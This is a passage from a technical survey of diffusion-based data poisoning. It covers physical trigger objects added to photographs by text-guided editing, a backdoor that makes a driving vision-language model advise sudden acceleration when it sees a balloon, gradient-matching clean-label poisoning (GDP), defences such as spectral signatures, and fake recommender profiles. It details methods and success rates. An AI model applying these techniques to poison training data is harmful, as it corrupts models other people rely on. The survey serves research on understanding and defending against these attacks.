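Latent diffusion is better suited to poisoning with visible content than with pixel-level patterns. A latent model can draw a yellow note on a stop sign because the note is a large, ordinary object and the decoder was trained on many like it. A precise pattern of changes of a few brightness levels may be lost in decoding, because the decoder was never trained to preserve it. The figures for the 0.125 pixel change do not apply directly to latent models, since the noise is added to the latent's numbers, each of which affects many pixels.

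## Adding trigger objects to photographs by text-guided editing, 2023 to 2025

A pattern of faint pixel changes is hard to use as a trigger against a system that takes images directly from its own camera, because the attacker cannot edit them before the system receives them. An ordinary object, such as the yellow note that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign, avoids this problem because anyone can place it in front of the camera. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) tested seven objects as triggers for face-recognition models, and all but one worked with all three network designs.

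To learn such a backdoor, a model needs many training photographs that contain the object, and someone has to take them. Yang, La and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, calculated that poisoning 5% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images would require 65,000 such photographs. Researchers may also need an ethics board's approval to photograph people or animals. It takes less work to use a text-guided diffusion model, which can add the object to existing photographs by following a written instruction.

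### Choosing, inserting and checking the object

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, automated the work with a three-part pipeline. In the first part, which chooses the object, a large language model receives the class names and proposes common objects that would look natural with every class. The pipeline inserts each candidate into a sample of photographs and keeps those it can insert convincingly more than half the time. The researchers used a red flower and a harness for photographs of dogs, and nuts and a strawberry for photographs of food.

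The second part inserts the object with an image editor. For the dogs and the food, this was Null-text Inversion, which works with a latent text-to-image model. It searches for the noise from which the model would regenerate the photograph, whereas SDEdit starts from a copy of the photograph with random noise added. It also adjusts the empty caption used in classifier-free guidance until the regenerated picture closely matches the original. It then generates the picture again from the same noise, with the object added to the caption.

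The third part uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether the object is there and suits the background. If not, the pipeline tries again with different settings, and drops the photograph after too many failures. This check raised the attack success rate by up to 10 percentage points. The attacker then changes the label, so a photograph of another breed, now with a red flower in it, enters the training set labeled "Maltese dog".

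The edit adds the flower but leaves the dog, its pose and the surrounding scene mostly unchanged, because the starting noise and most of the caption stay the same. The flower's position, size and lighting vary from picture to picture, whereas the "x" that Gu and colleagues put on digits was identical every time. The rest of the photograph isn't guaranteed to match the original pixel for pixel, because the whole picture passes through the latent model's encoder and decoder. Every edited photograph may therefore carry slight traces of this process that the clean ones lack.

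Wang and colleagues tested the method on 20,250 photographs of 15 dog breeds and 16,643 photographs of 11 kinds of food. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate on newly edited test images was between 90% and 97%, depending on the object and the network. Clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) fell by less than two percentage points, to between 84% and 93%. The researchers also took 100 photographs with each real object in the scene. The attack succeeded on 59% to 68% of these, and on 81% to 100% at a very high poisoning rate of 30%.

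They repeated the experiment on two other tasks. For an object detector trained on 19,352 images, the attacker wanted the model either to miss every object in the picture or to label every object as an aeroplane whenever a lemon or a beach ball was present. For a face-verification model trained on about 500,000 photographs, the triggers were green glasses and a bandana, and a poisoning rate of 1% was enough. Neither model lost much accuracy on clean test images.

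### Editing real photographs or generating from text alone

Wang and colleagues' pipeline needs photographs to edit, but Yang and colleagues also considered an attacker who has only a list of class names, generates a complete dataset and publishes it as bait. They worked with dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs, with "dog" as the attacker's class, and used 18,741 ImageNet training photographs for the editing experiments. They used a vision-language model to suggest objects to add based on the photographs. They took one of its suggestions, a book, and chose a tennis ball themselves. They preferred objects that appear fairly often with the subject, because a very common object would trigger the backdoor by accident and a very rare one would look odd. They then ranked the images with a scoring network trained on human preferences and discarded the implausible ones.

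The table gives the results, in percent, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The real photographs came from seven phones and a camera.

| Poisoned images | Object | Clean accuracy | Attack success, generated images | Clean accuracy, real photographs | Attack success, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Tennis ball | 94.9 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 81.7 |
| Edited | Book | 92.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 71.1 |
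| Text only | Tennis ball | 99.6 | 88.0 | 58.4 | 91.5 |
| Text only | Book | 99.8 | 96.9 | 61.2 | 57.8 |

The text-only method looks better than editing in every respect on generated test images, but the resulting model misclassifies about two in five real photographs even when no trigger is present. A victim who tested it on a few of their own pictures would probably reject the dataset. Editing keeps most of each real photograph, so the model keeps most of its accuracy. When the trigger was a tennis ball added by editing, halving the poisoning rate from 10% to 5% made little difference. When the trigger was a book and the images were generated from text alone, the attack's success rate on real photographs rose to 84% at a poisoning rate of 30%, then fell to 75% at 50%.

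The tennis-ball figures are probably somewhat too high. Of the 606 real photographs with a tennis ball, 164 show dogs, for which "dog" is the right answer. The published percentages fit a total of 601 photographs, which suggests they include the dogs. If the model recognised all the dogs, the 81.7% for edited images would fall to about 75% on the other four classes.

Text-only images usually had a large trigger object in the foreground, while the editor tended to add a small ball or put a book in the background. Yang and colleagues think the larger objects made the backdoor stronger but easier to detect. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches a trained model for a pattern that pushes any image into one class, flagged the models trained on text-only images and missed those trained on edited ones. Another defence, which retrains the suspect model under the guidance of a copy tuned on clean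 data, had the opposite result. It cut the attack success rate to 40% for the edited book but left it at 90% for the text-only book.

### A driving model that answers in words

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a model that uses images of the road to recommend an action in a sentence or two. The training data has no class labels to change, so the attacker has to alter the text. The image editor InstructPix2Pix adds an object such as a traffic cone, football or balloon to a photograph of the road. The unmodified driving model generates a safe response, which a language model rewrites to recommend sudden braking or acceleration.

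Ni and colleagues used 3,000 front-camera images from the nuScenes driving dataset. They trained on each poisoned sample together with its clean original, so half of the samples were poisoned. They assume an attacker who trains the model and then supplies it, which is a much stronger position than adding images to someone else's dataset.

One of the two models tested had attack success rates between 58% and 90% on 1,000 further road images edited in the same way. The false attack rate, the share of ordinary images that also produced the dangerous advice, was at most 3.7%. When the researchers trained without the clean originals, attack success rose to between 98% and 100%, but the model gave the same advice for nearly every ordinary image too, so it had not learned a backdoor. With the originals included, scores on two general tests of visual question answering fell by less than half a point.

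When shown 100 real photographs of people holding a red balloon, some taken by Ni and colleagues and others found online, the model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time. They tested only the model's written advice, not a moving car. Further training on 3,000 clean images from the back camera reduced the attack success rate to as low as zero, but they note that this takes about as much effort as tuning a clean model in the first place.

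### Does success on generated images predict success on real ones?

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) set out to close the gap in *DiffPhysBA*. They attacked person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras, by adding a purple bag to photographs of pedestrians at a poisoning rate of 20%. They counted an attack as successful if the target person appeared among the top ten matches, which is an easier test than requiring one wrong answer.

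An off-the-shelf diffusion model drew bags that did not suit small, blurry surveillance pictures. Sun, Jiang and colleagues corrected this with universal guidance from a re-identification network. The loss is small when that network still recognises the pedestrian, so the guidance favours edits that keep the person recognisable and match the style of the network's training pictures. Against one network, pasting the bag in gave 44% attack success in tests with real bags, compared with 58% for diffusion without guidance and 69% with it. FID, a standard measure of image quality, was nearly the same with and without guidance, so it would not have revealed this improvement.

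The table sets these results beside those of the other studies, again in percent.

| Study and task | Object | Poisoning rate | Success, generated images | Success, real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, dog breeds | Red flower | 5 | 95.7 | 65.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, objects go undetected | Beach ball | 10 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, objects become aeroplanes | Beach ball | 10 | 84.8 | 73.8 |
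| Wang and colleagues, face verification | Bandana | 1 | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Yang and colleagues, edited | Tennis ball | 10 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, text only | Book | 10 | 96.9 | 57.8 |
| Ni and colleagues, sudden acceleration | Balloon | 50 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| Sun, Jiang and colleagues, Swin network | Purple bag | 20 | 96.4 | 94.4 |
| Sun, Jiang and colleagues, PCB network | Purple bag | 20 | 95.8 | 69.4 |

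Attacks that succeeded on about 96% of generated images succeeded on anywhere from 58% to 94% of real ones, so success on generated images is a poor guide to success on real ones. This also holds within a single study. Wang and colleagues report eight combinations of object and network for dogs and food at the 5% rate, and the correlation between generated and real success across them is almost exactly zero. With only 100 photographs per object, chance could explain most of the differences among the real results, but not the drop of 24 to 38 points from generated to real images in all eight combinations.

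The attack succeeded only 65% of the time with real flowers in real scenes. Another test by Wang and colleagues counts against blur and odd lighting as the cause. They printed edited pictures of dogs with red flowers and photographed the prints, and the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time, though the percentages suggest that they used only 42 prints. Photographing the flowers therefore did little to reduce success when the editor had drawn them.

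Part of the explanation is probably how much the object varies. Yang and colleagues note that tennis balls look alike everywhere, while books come in all colours and thicknesses, and their book results are less reliable. Some models may also partly learn the traces the editor leaves. Training and test images come from the same editor, so a model could score well by recognising those traces and then do worse on real photographs, which lack them. Passing clean photographs through the editor without adding an object would test this directly. Successes with real objects can't come from such traces, so they are much better evidence that the threat is real.

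The choice of network also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. The Swin network lost only two points with real bags. The same design dropped from 91% to 56% when it was trained on a different dataset and tested on computer-rendered pedestrians carrying purple bags.

### Wrong labels, and an attempt to do without them

Anyone checking the data would quickly notice a chair with a tennis ball on it labelled "dog". In a test by Wang and colleagues, 40 people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell edited pictures of dogs in harnesses from genuine ones, but they were judging whether the harness looked real, not whether the label was right. Wrong labels are harder to notice when the classes are dog breeds, since many people could not say whether a dog is a Maltese. Even so, the simple filter that Turner and colleagues used, a classifier trained on a small trusted set, might pick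 out many of the mislabelled pictures. Anyone who reads the rewritten driving advice can spot it just as easily, but a customer who receives only the finished model never sees it.

Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, a study that the NeurIPS conference listed in 2025, try to remove this weakness. They point out that mislabelled samples are especially conspicuous when all of them contain the same visible object. In their attack, the poisoned photographs contain no trigger object and keep their correct labels. The attacker makes small changes δ to the pixels of a few images from the target class, chosen so that training on them has nearly the same effect as training on mislabelled photographs of the trigger:

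choose δ to minimise D(θ(δ), θ*),

where θ(δ) are the weights that result from the altered images, θ* are those that would result from the mislabelled photographs, and D measures the distance between them. This is another nested optimisation, and again an exact solution is out of reach for a large network. Dao and colleagues tried three approximations. One makes the weights follow a similar path during training, and another makes the individual training updates point in similar directions. The cheapest compares only what a network extracts from the images:

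‖ average of f(x̃) − average of f(x + δ) ‖²,

where f gives a network's internal features, x̃ ranges over real photographs with the trigger, and x + δ over the altered images. Dao and colleagues report that in difficult cases, where the backdoor has to work under varied real conditions, their attack can even outperform attacks with wrong labels. Their attacker knows the design of the victim's network, and the victim fine-tunes a model that somebody has already trained on a large dataset.

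The method follows gradients to adjust the pixels of existing photographs, much as Huang and colleagues did in 2020, and does not use diffusion. It also needs real photographs of the trigger to imitate, and Dao and colleagues collected 9,790 of them for faces and 1,406 for animals. Correct labels therefore required the photography that text-guided editing was supposed to make unnecessary.

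## Guiding generation with a poisoning loss, 2024

Dao and colleagues made their poison by changing the pixels of existing photographs, as most clean-label attacks do. Souri and colleagues argue that some images suit poisoning much better than others. Their method, Guided Diffusion Poisoning (GDP), generates suitable starting images with a diffusion model and then changes their pixels. They presented it in 2024 at an AI safety workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

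GDP's premise comes from an earlier backdoor attack, *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), which altered 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. When the 500 were picked at random from one class, 34% of triggered test images fooled the trained model. This rose to 63% when the attack used the images with the largest training gradients, meaning those that would change the model's weights the most. GDP tries to generate images that work better than any already in the dataset.

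### Matching gradients

GDP builds on attacks that replace the nested optimisation with a problem about single training steps. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and each training step moves a model's weights a small distance in the opposite direction. This section uses φ for the classifier's weights to distinguish them from the denoising network's θ.

In one experiment, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, wanted a classifier to label a particular photograph of an otter "Labrador retriever". Putting the otter into the training data under that label would be the obvious way to do it, but anyone checking the data could see the mistake. The photograph would affect the weights only through its gradient,

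g_adv = ∇_φ L(otter, "Labrador retriever"),

where L is the classifier's loss. Correctly labelled photographs of Labradors would have much the same effect if their gradients pointed the same way. Geiping and colleagues therefore changed the pixels of such photographs to minimise

1 − cos(g, g_adv), with cos(g, g_adv) = (g · g_adv) / (‖g‖ · ‖g_adv‖),

where g is the combined gradient of the altered photographs. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores their lengths, which change too much during training to be worth matching.

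A positive cosine helps the attacker at every step. Now let g be the gradient of the whole training loss, clean images included, and let α be the size of the step. L_adv is again the attacker's loss, and K is a limit on how quickly its gradient changes from one set of weights to another. Then

L_adv(φ − α·g) ≤ L_adv(φ) − α · ‖g‖ · ‖g_adv‖ · cos(g, g_adv) + α² · K · ‖g‖².

The last term contains α², so for small steps the middle term outweighs it, and the attacker's loss falls whenever the cosine is positive. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the cosine stays above a fixed positive number and the steps are small enough, g_adv shrinks to zero. The victim's ordinary training then minimises the attacker's loss, at least locally.

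The attacker can't guarantee that assumption, because the gradients would have to match at all the weights that the victim's training passes through, and the attack matches them only at the weights of one trained surrogate. Geiping and colleagues found that during training on clean data, the gradients tended to point away from g_adv, but on poisoned data their average cosine similarity with g_adv stayed positive throughout.

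Gradient matching also takes far less computation than looking ahead through training steps. Geiping and colleagues calculate that the method of Huang and colleagues takes as much computation as 8,893 full passes through the training data, while gradient matching takes about as much as one. They estimate that poisoning ImageNet with the older method would take more than 500 days on one graphics card. Gradient matching took less than four hours of graphics-card time.

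*Sleeper Agent* applies the same cosine to backdoors that work on images from one class. The trigger is a small coloured patch that appears in none of the training images, so nobody can find it by looking through them. Souri, Fowl and colleagues also retrained the surrogate several times while crafting the poison, because a model trained on clean data is a poor guide to one trained on poisoned data. With retraining, 500 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 85%, but 50 gave only 25%. The gradients of 50 poisoned images have to compete with those of nearly 50,000 clean ones. GDP is meant for such small numbers of poisoned images.

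### From noise to poison

GDP generates its starting images with the method of Bansal and colleagues, which can guide a diffusion model with any loss. Two losses act on the predicted noise at each step:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) + s_class · ∇ ℓ_class(x̂_0) + s_poison · ∇ ℓ_poison(x̂_0).

The class loss ℓ_class is small when a trained classifier assigns the estimated clean image x̂_0 to the class it will be labelled with. The poisoning loss ℓ_poison is 1 − cos(g, g_adv), where g is the gradient that x̂_0 would produce in training with that label. This loss is computed from gradients with respect to the classifier's weights, and the guidance then differentiates it with respect to the pixels. In the otter example, the result shows how each pixel of the partly generated Labrador image should change so that training on the image pushes the model further towards classifying the otter as a Labrador.

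Geiping and colleagues point out that if the attacker could change the pixels without limit, the best match for the otter's gradient would be the otter itself. Strong guidance from the poisoning loss would therefore tend to produce otters labelled "Labrador retriever". Souri and colleagues prevent this by giving the poisoning loss a very low strength, while the class loss keeps the picture in its class. Even at this low strength, when they generated birds for several target images from CIFAR-10, the birds took on the colours of each target but remained birds.

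*Witches' Brew* and *Sleeper Agent* match the combined gradient of all the poisoned images. GDP instead computes a cosine similarity for each image separately, which Souri and colleagues found produced better images. This also gives each image its own score, which the last stage of the method needs.

The second stage runs an existing attack on the generated images, *Witches' Brew* for targeted poisoning or *Sleeper Agent* for backdoors. In the main tests, the attack can change each colour value by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Because of this limit, it can search only a small neighbourhood around the starting image, so it works better if that neighbourhood already contains effective poison.

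Diffusion starts from random noise, so some of the generated images are ineffective as poison. The third stage therefore computes the poisoning loss of every finished image and keeps those with the lowest loss, up to the poison budget. These replace randomly chosen training images of the same class, so the dataset stays the same size.

### Results with very few images

In the main tests, the attacker has the training data and knows the design of the victim's network, ResNet-18, but not its weights. The victim trains the network from scratch. The table gives success rates in percent for changes of up to 16 levels. The earlier attack is *Witches' Brew* in the targeted tests and *Sleeper Agent* in the backdoor tests.

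| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training data | Earlier attack | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0 | 30 |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 20 | 70 |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 50 | 0.004% | 0 | 50 |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 20 | 80 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 13.44 | 35.28 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 29.11 | 47.71 |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 3.50 | 14.00 |

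Ordinary accuracy did not suffer. On CIFAR-10 it was about 92% with or without the poison.

An outsider could poison this small a share of a training set. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned data, cites a demonstration that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains it still linked to. Both ImageNet budgets are below 0.01%, and the CIFAR-10 budgets are five and ten times that share.

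The results and a test with an older attack both support the premise that starting images matter. The older attack, from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), also keeps the trigger out of the training data. With 50 poisoned images, it succeeded 1.5% of the time when it started from real photographs and 17.6% with GDP's images.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the poisoning loss. Unlike *Witches' Brew*, GDP both generates its images under guidance and discards the weakest ones. Souri and colleagues don't report testing unguided diffusion images, or a surplus of real photographs filtered the same way. *Sleeper Agent* is a tougher comparison because it already selects its images, though by the size of their gradients rather than how well they match.

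A limit of 16 levels is also rather large, and Souri and colleagues acknowledge that changes of this size are easier to spot, for example when someone labels the images by hand. At 8 levels, 50 images gave a targeted success rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 and a backdoor success rate of 12.89%, compared with 0% for *Witches' Brew* and 6.91% for *Sleeper Agent*. On ImageNet, where images have many more pixels, targeted success at 8 levels was still 40% with 50 images.

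### When the attacker does not know the network

Souri and colleagues also crafted poison on ResNet-18 and tested it on other network architectures. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Attack | Victim's network | Poisoned images | Earlier attack | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | ResNet-34 | 50 | 20.00 | 37.50 |
| Targeted | ResNet-34 | 100 | 35.00 | 52.50 |
| Targeted | MobileNet-V2 | 100 | 0 | 13.75 |
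| Backdoor | ResNet-34 | 50 | 15.74 | 39.64 |
| Backdoor | MobileNet-V2 | 50 | 9.20 | 13.24 |
| Backdoor | VGG11 | 50 | 11.20 | 12.62 |

Most of the benefit carries over to ResNet-34, a deeper version of ResNet-18. On the two less similar designs, GDP's backdoors worked about one time in eight, only slightly more often than *Sleeper Agent*'s. The guidance follows gradients from one network, so some of its benefit is probably limited to similar networks.

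An attacker who may not know the victim's network can craft poison on several networks at once. Using six surrogate networks, two of each of three designs, raised the success rate of 50 poisoned images on VGG11 to 19.30%. On ResNet-18 the rate was 24.16%, about half the rate for poison made on that network alone.

### Ten targets behind each percentage

Souri and colleagues average each result over ten randomly chosen pairs of a target and a poison class. The targeted success rates in the main tests are all multiples of 10%, as they would be if the researchers trained one victim model for each pair. If so, the rates of 70% and 20% represent seven and two successes in ten trials. The usual 95% confidence intervals for the true rates are then 35% to 93% and 3% to 56%, respectively. If the two attacks were equally effective, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

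The evidence for GDP is stronger when the tests are taken together. GDP did better than *Witches' Brew* in all twelve of their direct comparisons on targeted poisoning. In the four ImageNet settings combined, GDP succeeded in 22 of 40 trials and *Witches' Brew* in 3 of 40. These trials may have reused the same targets, so they are not fully independent, but luck is unlikely to explain such a consistent advantage. The size of the advantage is much less certain.

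Figures such as 37.5% and 13.75% in the tests on other networks suggest eight victim models per pair, the number Geiping and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. More models per target reduce the effect of chance in training, but they don't help if the ten targets happen to be unusually easy or hard.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much targets differ in difficulty. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, they ran a gradient-matching attack toward each of the nine wrong labels, 900 attacks in all. Each attack had a budget of 500 images and was tried eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of their trials. Photographs that a clean model classified correctly throughout its training were harder to attack. Xu and colleagues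 argue that researchers should report results on the hardest targets, because an average over random ones hides how often an attack fails. They tested ordinary gradient matching, but the same concern applies to GDP's averages.

Backdoor results also depend on the classes involved. Souri, Fowl and colleagues found that success could range from low to nearly complete between pairs of classes. With 50 images, they reported 24.71% success with a standard error of 4.1 points, so the 29.11% for the same attack in the 2024 tests is an ordinary fluctuation. GDP's lead of nearly 19 points is much larger, but the 2024 tables don't include standard errors.

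### Do people agree with the labels?

An image generated with classifier guidance can fool the classifier without showing the intended class, so Souri and colleagues had people check the labels. They mixed 500 of GDP's starting images with 500 natural CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 per class in each group, and asked participants to sort them into the ten classes. The participants did not know which images were generated. Their answers matched the labels for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the natural ones.

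This is good evidence that the starting images are clean-label. The higher score for the generated images is unsurprising because the class loss favours pictures that are easy to recognise, and some real photographs are hard to recognise.

But the participants saw these images before the second stage. They never saw the finished poison, which contains changes of up to 16 levels. They also weren't asked whether an image looked generated or tampered with, and someone might recognise a bird but still wonder about odd speckles in the sky. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which hides many flaws that would be visible in a full-sized photograph, and the study included no ImageNet pictures.

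### Seven defences

Souri and colleagues' results against seven defences are more mixed than their claim that the attacks bypass all of them. The table gives the results for 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, in percent, with accuracy taken from the backdoor tests.

| Defence | What it does | Backdoor success | Accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.71 | 92.15 | 70 |
| Spectral signatures | Removes training images with unusual features | 16.21 | 90.13 | 50 |
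| Mixup | Trains on blends of two images | 24.40 | 91.66 | 40 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Unlearns samples with suspiciously low loss | 27.56 | 89.95 | Not tested |
| Differentially private training | Adds noise to the training gradients | 27.65 | 91.47 | 50 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Removes sensitive neurons | 29.89 | 82.52 | Not tested |
| STRIP | Rejects suspicious inputs after training | 39.21 | 91.96 | Not tested |
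| Neural Cleanse | Searches the model for a trigger | 47.71 | 92.15 | Not tested |

None of the defences stopped the attack entirely, so the claim that it bypasses them is true if "bypass" means only that some attacks still get through. A model that gives the attacker's answer for one triggered image in six is not safe. But spectral signatures cut backdoor success by two thirds while lowering accuracy by about two points. Mixup, a training technique that many developers use anyway, halved backdoor success and lowered accuracy by half a point. With either defence, GDP succeeded less often than *Sleeper Agent* had against an undefended model.

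The targeted attack was tested against only three of the seven defences. With ten trials, a fall from 70% to 50% is two fewer successes, so the differences between those three defences mean little.

Souri and colleagues chose settings for each defence that kept accuracy fairly high. Harsher settings can counter poisoning more effectively but may make the model much less accurate. In Geiping and colleagues' tests of differentially private training, getting the success rate of *Witches' Brew* below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. GDP's tests also applied each defence separately, so they don't show how well two defences that each reduce accuracy only slightly would work together.

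Neural Cleanse had no effect because it failed to identify the attacked class. This may be because it searches for a trigger that works on any image, while GDP's trigger is designed for images from a single class.

### Why spectral signatures worked

The best result in the table belongs to a method designed for cruder attacks. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, they record the features R(x_i) that the network computes for every image, and they find the direction v in which these features vary most. A small group of poisoned images that differs consistently from the rest will stretch the data along the line between the two groups, so v tends to point that way. With R̄ as the average of the features, each image gets the score

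τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².

The defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images the defender expects.

Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε,

where the two μ are the groups' average features, ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is a limit on the variance within each group. When a tenth of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 8σ apart. GDP's 50 images make up a hundredth of a CIFAR-10 class, and the required distance grows to about 24σ. The filter can succeed at shorter distances, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

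Wrong labels make the distance large. In one test, Tran and colleagues added 500 marked pictures of planes labelled "bird". The filter missed only seven of them, and the attack's success rate fell from 89.8% to 1.5%. Clean-label poison is harder to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* applied the filter to classes with 100 poisoned images among 800, and for most pairs of classes the filter found none of them.

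The filter therefore worked better against GDP than one might have expected. Souri and colleagues do not report how many poisoned images it removed, but their other results allow a rough guess. With 25 poisoned images instead of 50, GDP's backdoor still worked 35% of the time. The filter lowered that rate to 16%, which suggests that it removed well over half of the poisoned images, or at least the most effective ones. It probably also removed many clean images, because losing 75 images out of 50,000 would hardly lower accuracy by two points.

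The filter may work because gradient matching makes the poisoned images resemble one another inside the network, since they should all push the weights the same way. The filter also worked fairly well against *Sleeper Agent*, where it cut the attack's success rate with 500 images from 85% to 37%, so the weakness does not seem to come from diffusion. However, Geiping and colleagues found that a different outlier filter did little better than chance against *Witches' Brew*. Counting the poisoned images that each filter removes would help test the explanation.

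### The cost of generating poison

GDP needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the victim's model, and training one takes all or most of that data. Souri and colleagues didn't need to train one for their experiments because public diffusion models already existed for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attacker who wants to poison a company's private collection of X-rays, for example, would have neither a suitable model nor the images to train one. Souri and colleagues suggest trying a general text-to-image model with suitable prompts instead.

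Generation is also slow. Each guided step must compute how the pixels affect the classifier's gradient, in addition to the usual denoising, and the last stage discards many of the resulting images. Souri and colleagues ask whether a more reliable method could avoid the need for these extra images, and whether equally good starting images could be found without diffusion.

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, use a simpler form of guidance in a clean-label backdoor attack on vision-language models. Instead of matching gradients, they compare features. At each step, their method changes the diffusion model's score to

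score + λ_I · ∇ S_I(image, triggered image) + λ_T · ∇ S_T(image, caption of the triggered image).

S_I and S_T measure similarity with CLIP, a public network that represents images and text in a shared set of features, and λ_I and λ_T set the strength of each term. The guidance no longer involves the gradient of a classifier's weights, so it avoids the computation GDP needs for that gradient. The method changes only the part of the photograph that matters most to an image classifier and keeps the rest of the original.

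Guo and colleagues report attack success rates above 80% on captioning and question answering, with an attacker who does not know the design of the victim's model. They show that guided diffusion can make clean-label poison without gradient matching, but they do not show whether the simpler guidance would also improve GDP. The two attacks have different victims, and Guo and colleagues' overview of earlier methods includes *Sleeper Agent* but not GDP.

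## Fake user profiles for recommender systems, 2024 to 2025

The poisoned samples in the studies so far were images, some with text attached. Recommender systems learn from records of what each user watched, bought or rated, and anyone who can open an account can add to those records. In a shilling attack, someone invents users whose histories make the system recommend a chosen "target item" more or less often. Lin, Chen and colleagues call an attack that aims to promote the item a push attack and one that aims to demote it a nuke attack in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022). The diffusion studies test push attacks.

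Many recommenders represent each user and item as a list of numbers called an embedding. To predict a user's interest in an item, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. Training gives similar embeddings to items that the same people choose. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller with uncompetitive headphones. The seller creates fake accounts that rate the headphones highly along with popular electronics, and the system learns to show the headphones to people who like those products. A single fake account rarely has much effect because a recommendation draws on many users' records, so attackers add a group of accounts.

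### Structure in a list of interactions

The simplest user profile is a row of zeros and ones with one entry per item. MovieLens-100K, a standard collection of film ratings, covers 943 users and 1,682 films, and the average user has rated 106 of them.

Films in a user profile are numbered arbitrarily, so neighbouring entries aren't related the way neighbouring pixels in a picture of a 7 often are, as parts of the same stroke. A profile's structure comes from which films occur together, how popular they are and how many there are. A fake user with 106 films picked at random has a plausible number of films, but the selection probably doesn't resemble a real user's taste.

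A user profile has no label, so the distinction between clean-label and mislabelled poison doesn't apply. Instead, a fake profile needs to resemble those of real users. A statistical detector usually checks this, since few people would read through thousands of profiles.

Gaussian noise doesn't suit user profiles that record each film as 1 (watched) or 0 (not watched), because it would produce values in between, such as 0.7. The two main diffusion attacks therefore add the noise to an encoded profile, as latent diffusion does with encoded images.

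### Conditioning on the target item

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe *ToDA*, short for Target-oriented Diffusion Attacker, as a pioneering use of diffusion for shilling. An encoder compresses a real user's profile into 64 numbers, and diffusion runs on those numbers. To make a fake user, ToDA adds noise to a real profile's encoding, removes the noise step by step and decodes the result into a new list of items. The procedure resembles SDEdit, which starts from a noised picture. Without further information, ToDA would produce variations on real users that favour no particular item.

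ToDA therefore gives the denoising network a feature vector v for the target item. To compute it, ToDA first averages, for each item, the encoded profiles of everyone who chose that item. A graph network then passes these vectors along the links between users and items. If the target is an obscure western with three viewers, its initial vector is based on only three profiles, but the graph adds information from people who watched other films that those three also watched.

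The vector enters through cross-attention:

attention = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V,

where Q comes from the noisy profile, K and V come from the target items, and d is a scaling constant. If there are several targets, the softmax gives more weight to those that fit the profile best. With only one target, its weight is always 1, so every profile receives the same vector.

The training loss is the usual error in the predicted noise, with no term that rewards promoting the item. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it leaves unclear where the attack's strength comes from. The published training procedure draws users at random and takes the target items as a separate input, and it never pairs an item with the users who chose it. If v is the same for every training profile, it carries no information about any of them, and a perfectly trained network would ignore it.

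When Liu and colleagues removed the target conditioning, the share of users who were recommended the target nevertheless fell from 11.6% to 8.4% on MovieLens-100K. The change also removed the graph and the attention layer, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the information about the target. Giving the complete system a different item's vector would isolate it.

### A shared embedding space and a push apart

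Qiao and colleagues object that ToDA ignores what kind of user would choose the target, and that its fake users cluster around the target's signal. Their dispersive latent diffusion attack, DLDA, changes the conditioning, the training loss and the space in which diffusion runs.

ToDA's encoder learns to compress and restore profiles. DLDA instead trains a small recommender on a quarter of the data and uses its embeddings, so users and items lie in the same space from the start. Additional training terms pull each user's embedding towards those of the items the user chose and keep the embeddings spread out overall.

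DLDA conditions each denoising step on the embeddings of the target item and of a real user who chose it. The network applies attention to each embedding to get a vector, then adds both vectors to the noisy embedding. Generation starts from pure noise, so no single real profile serves as the template.

The loss has an extra term that discourages similarity:

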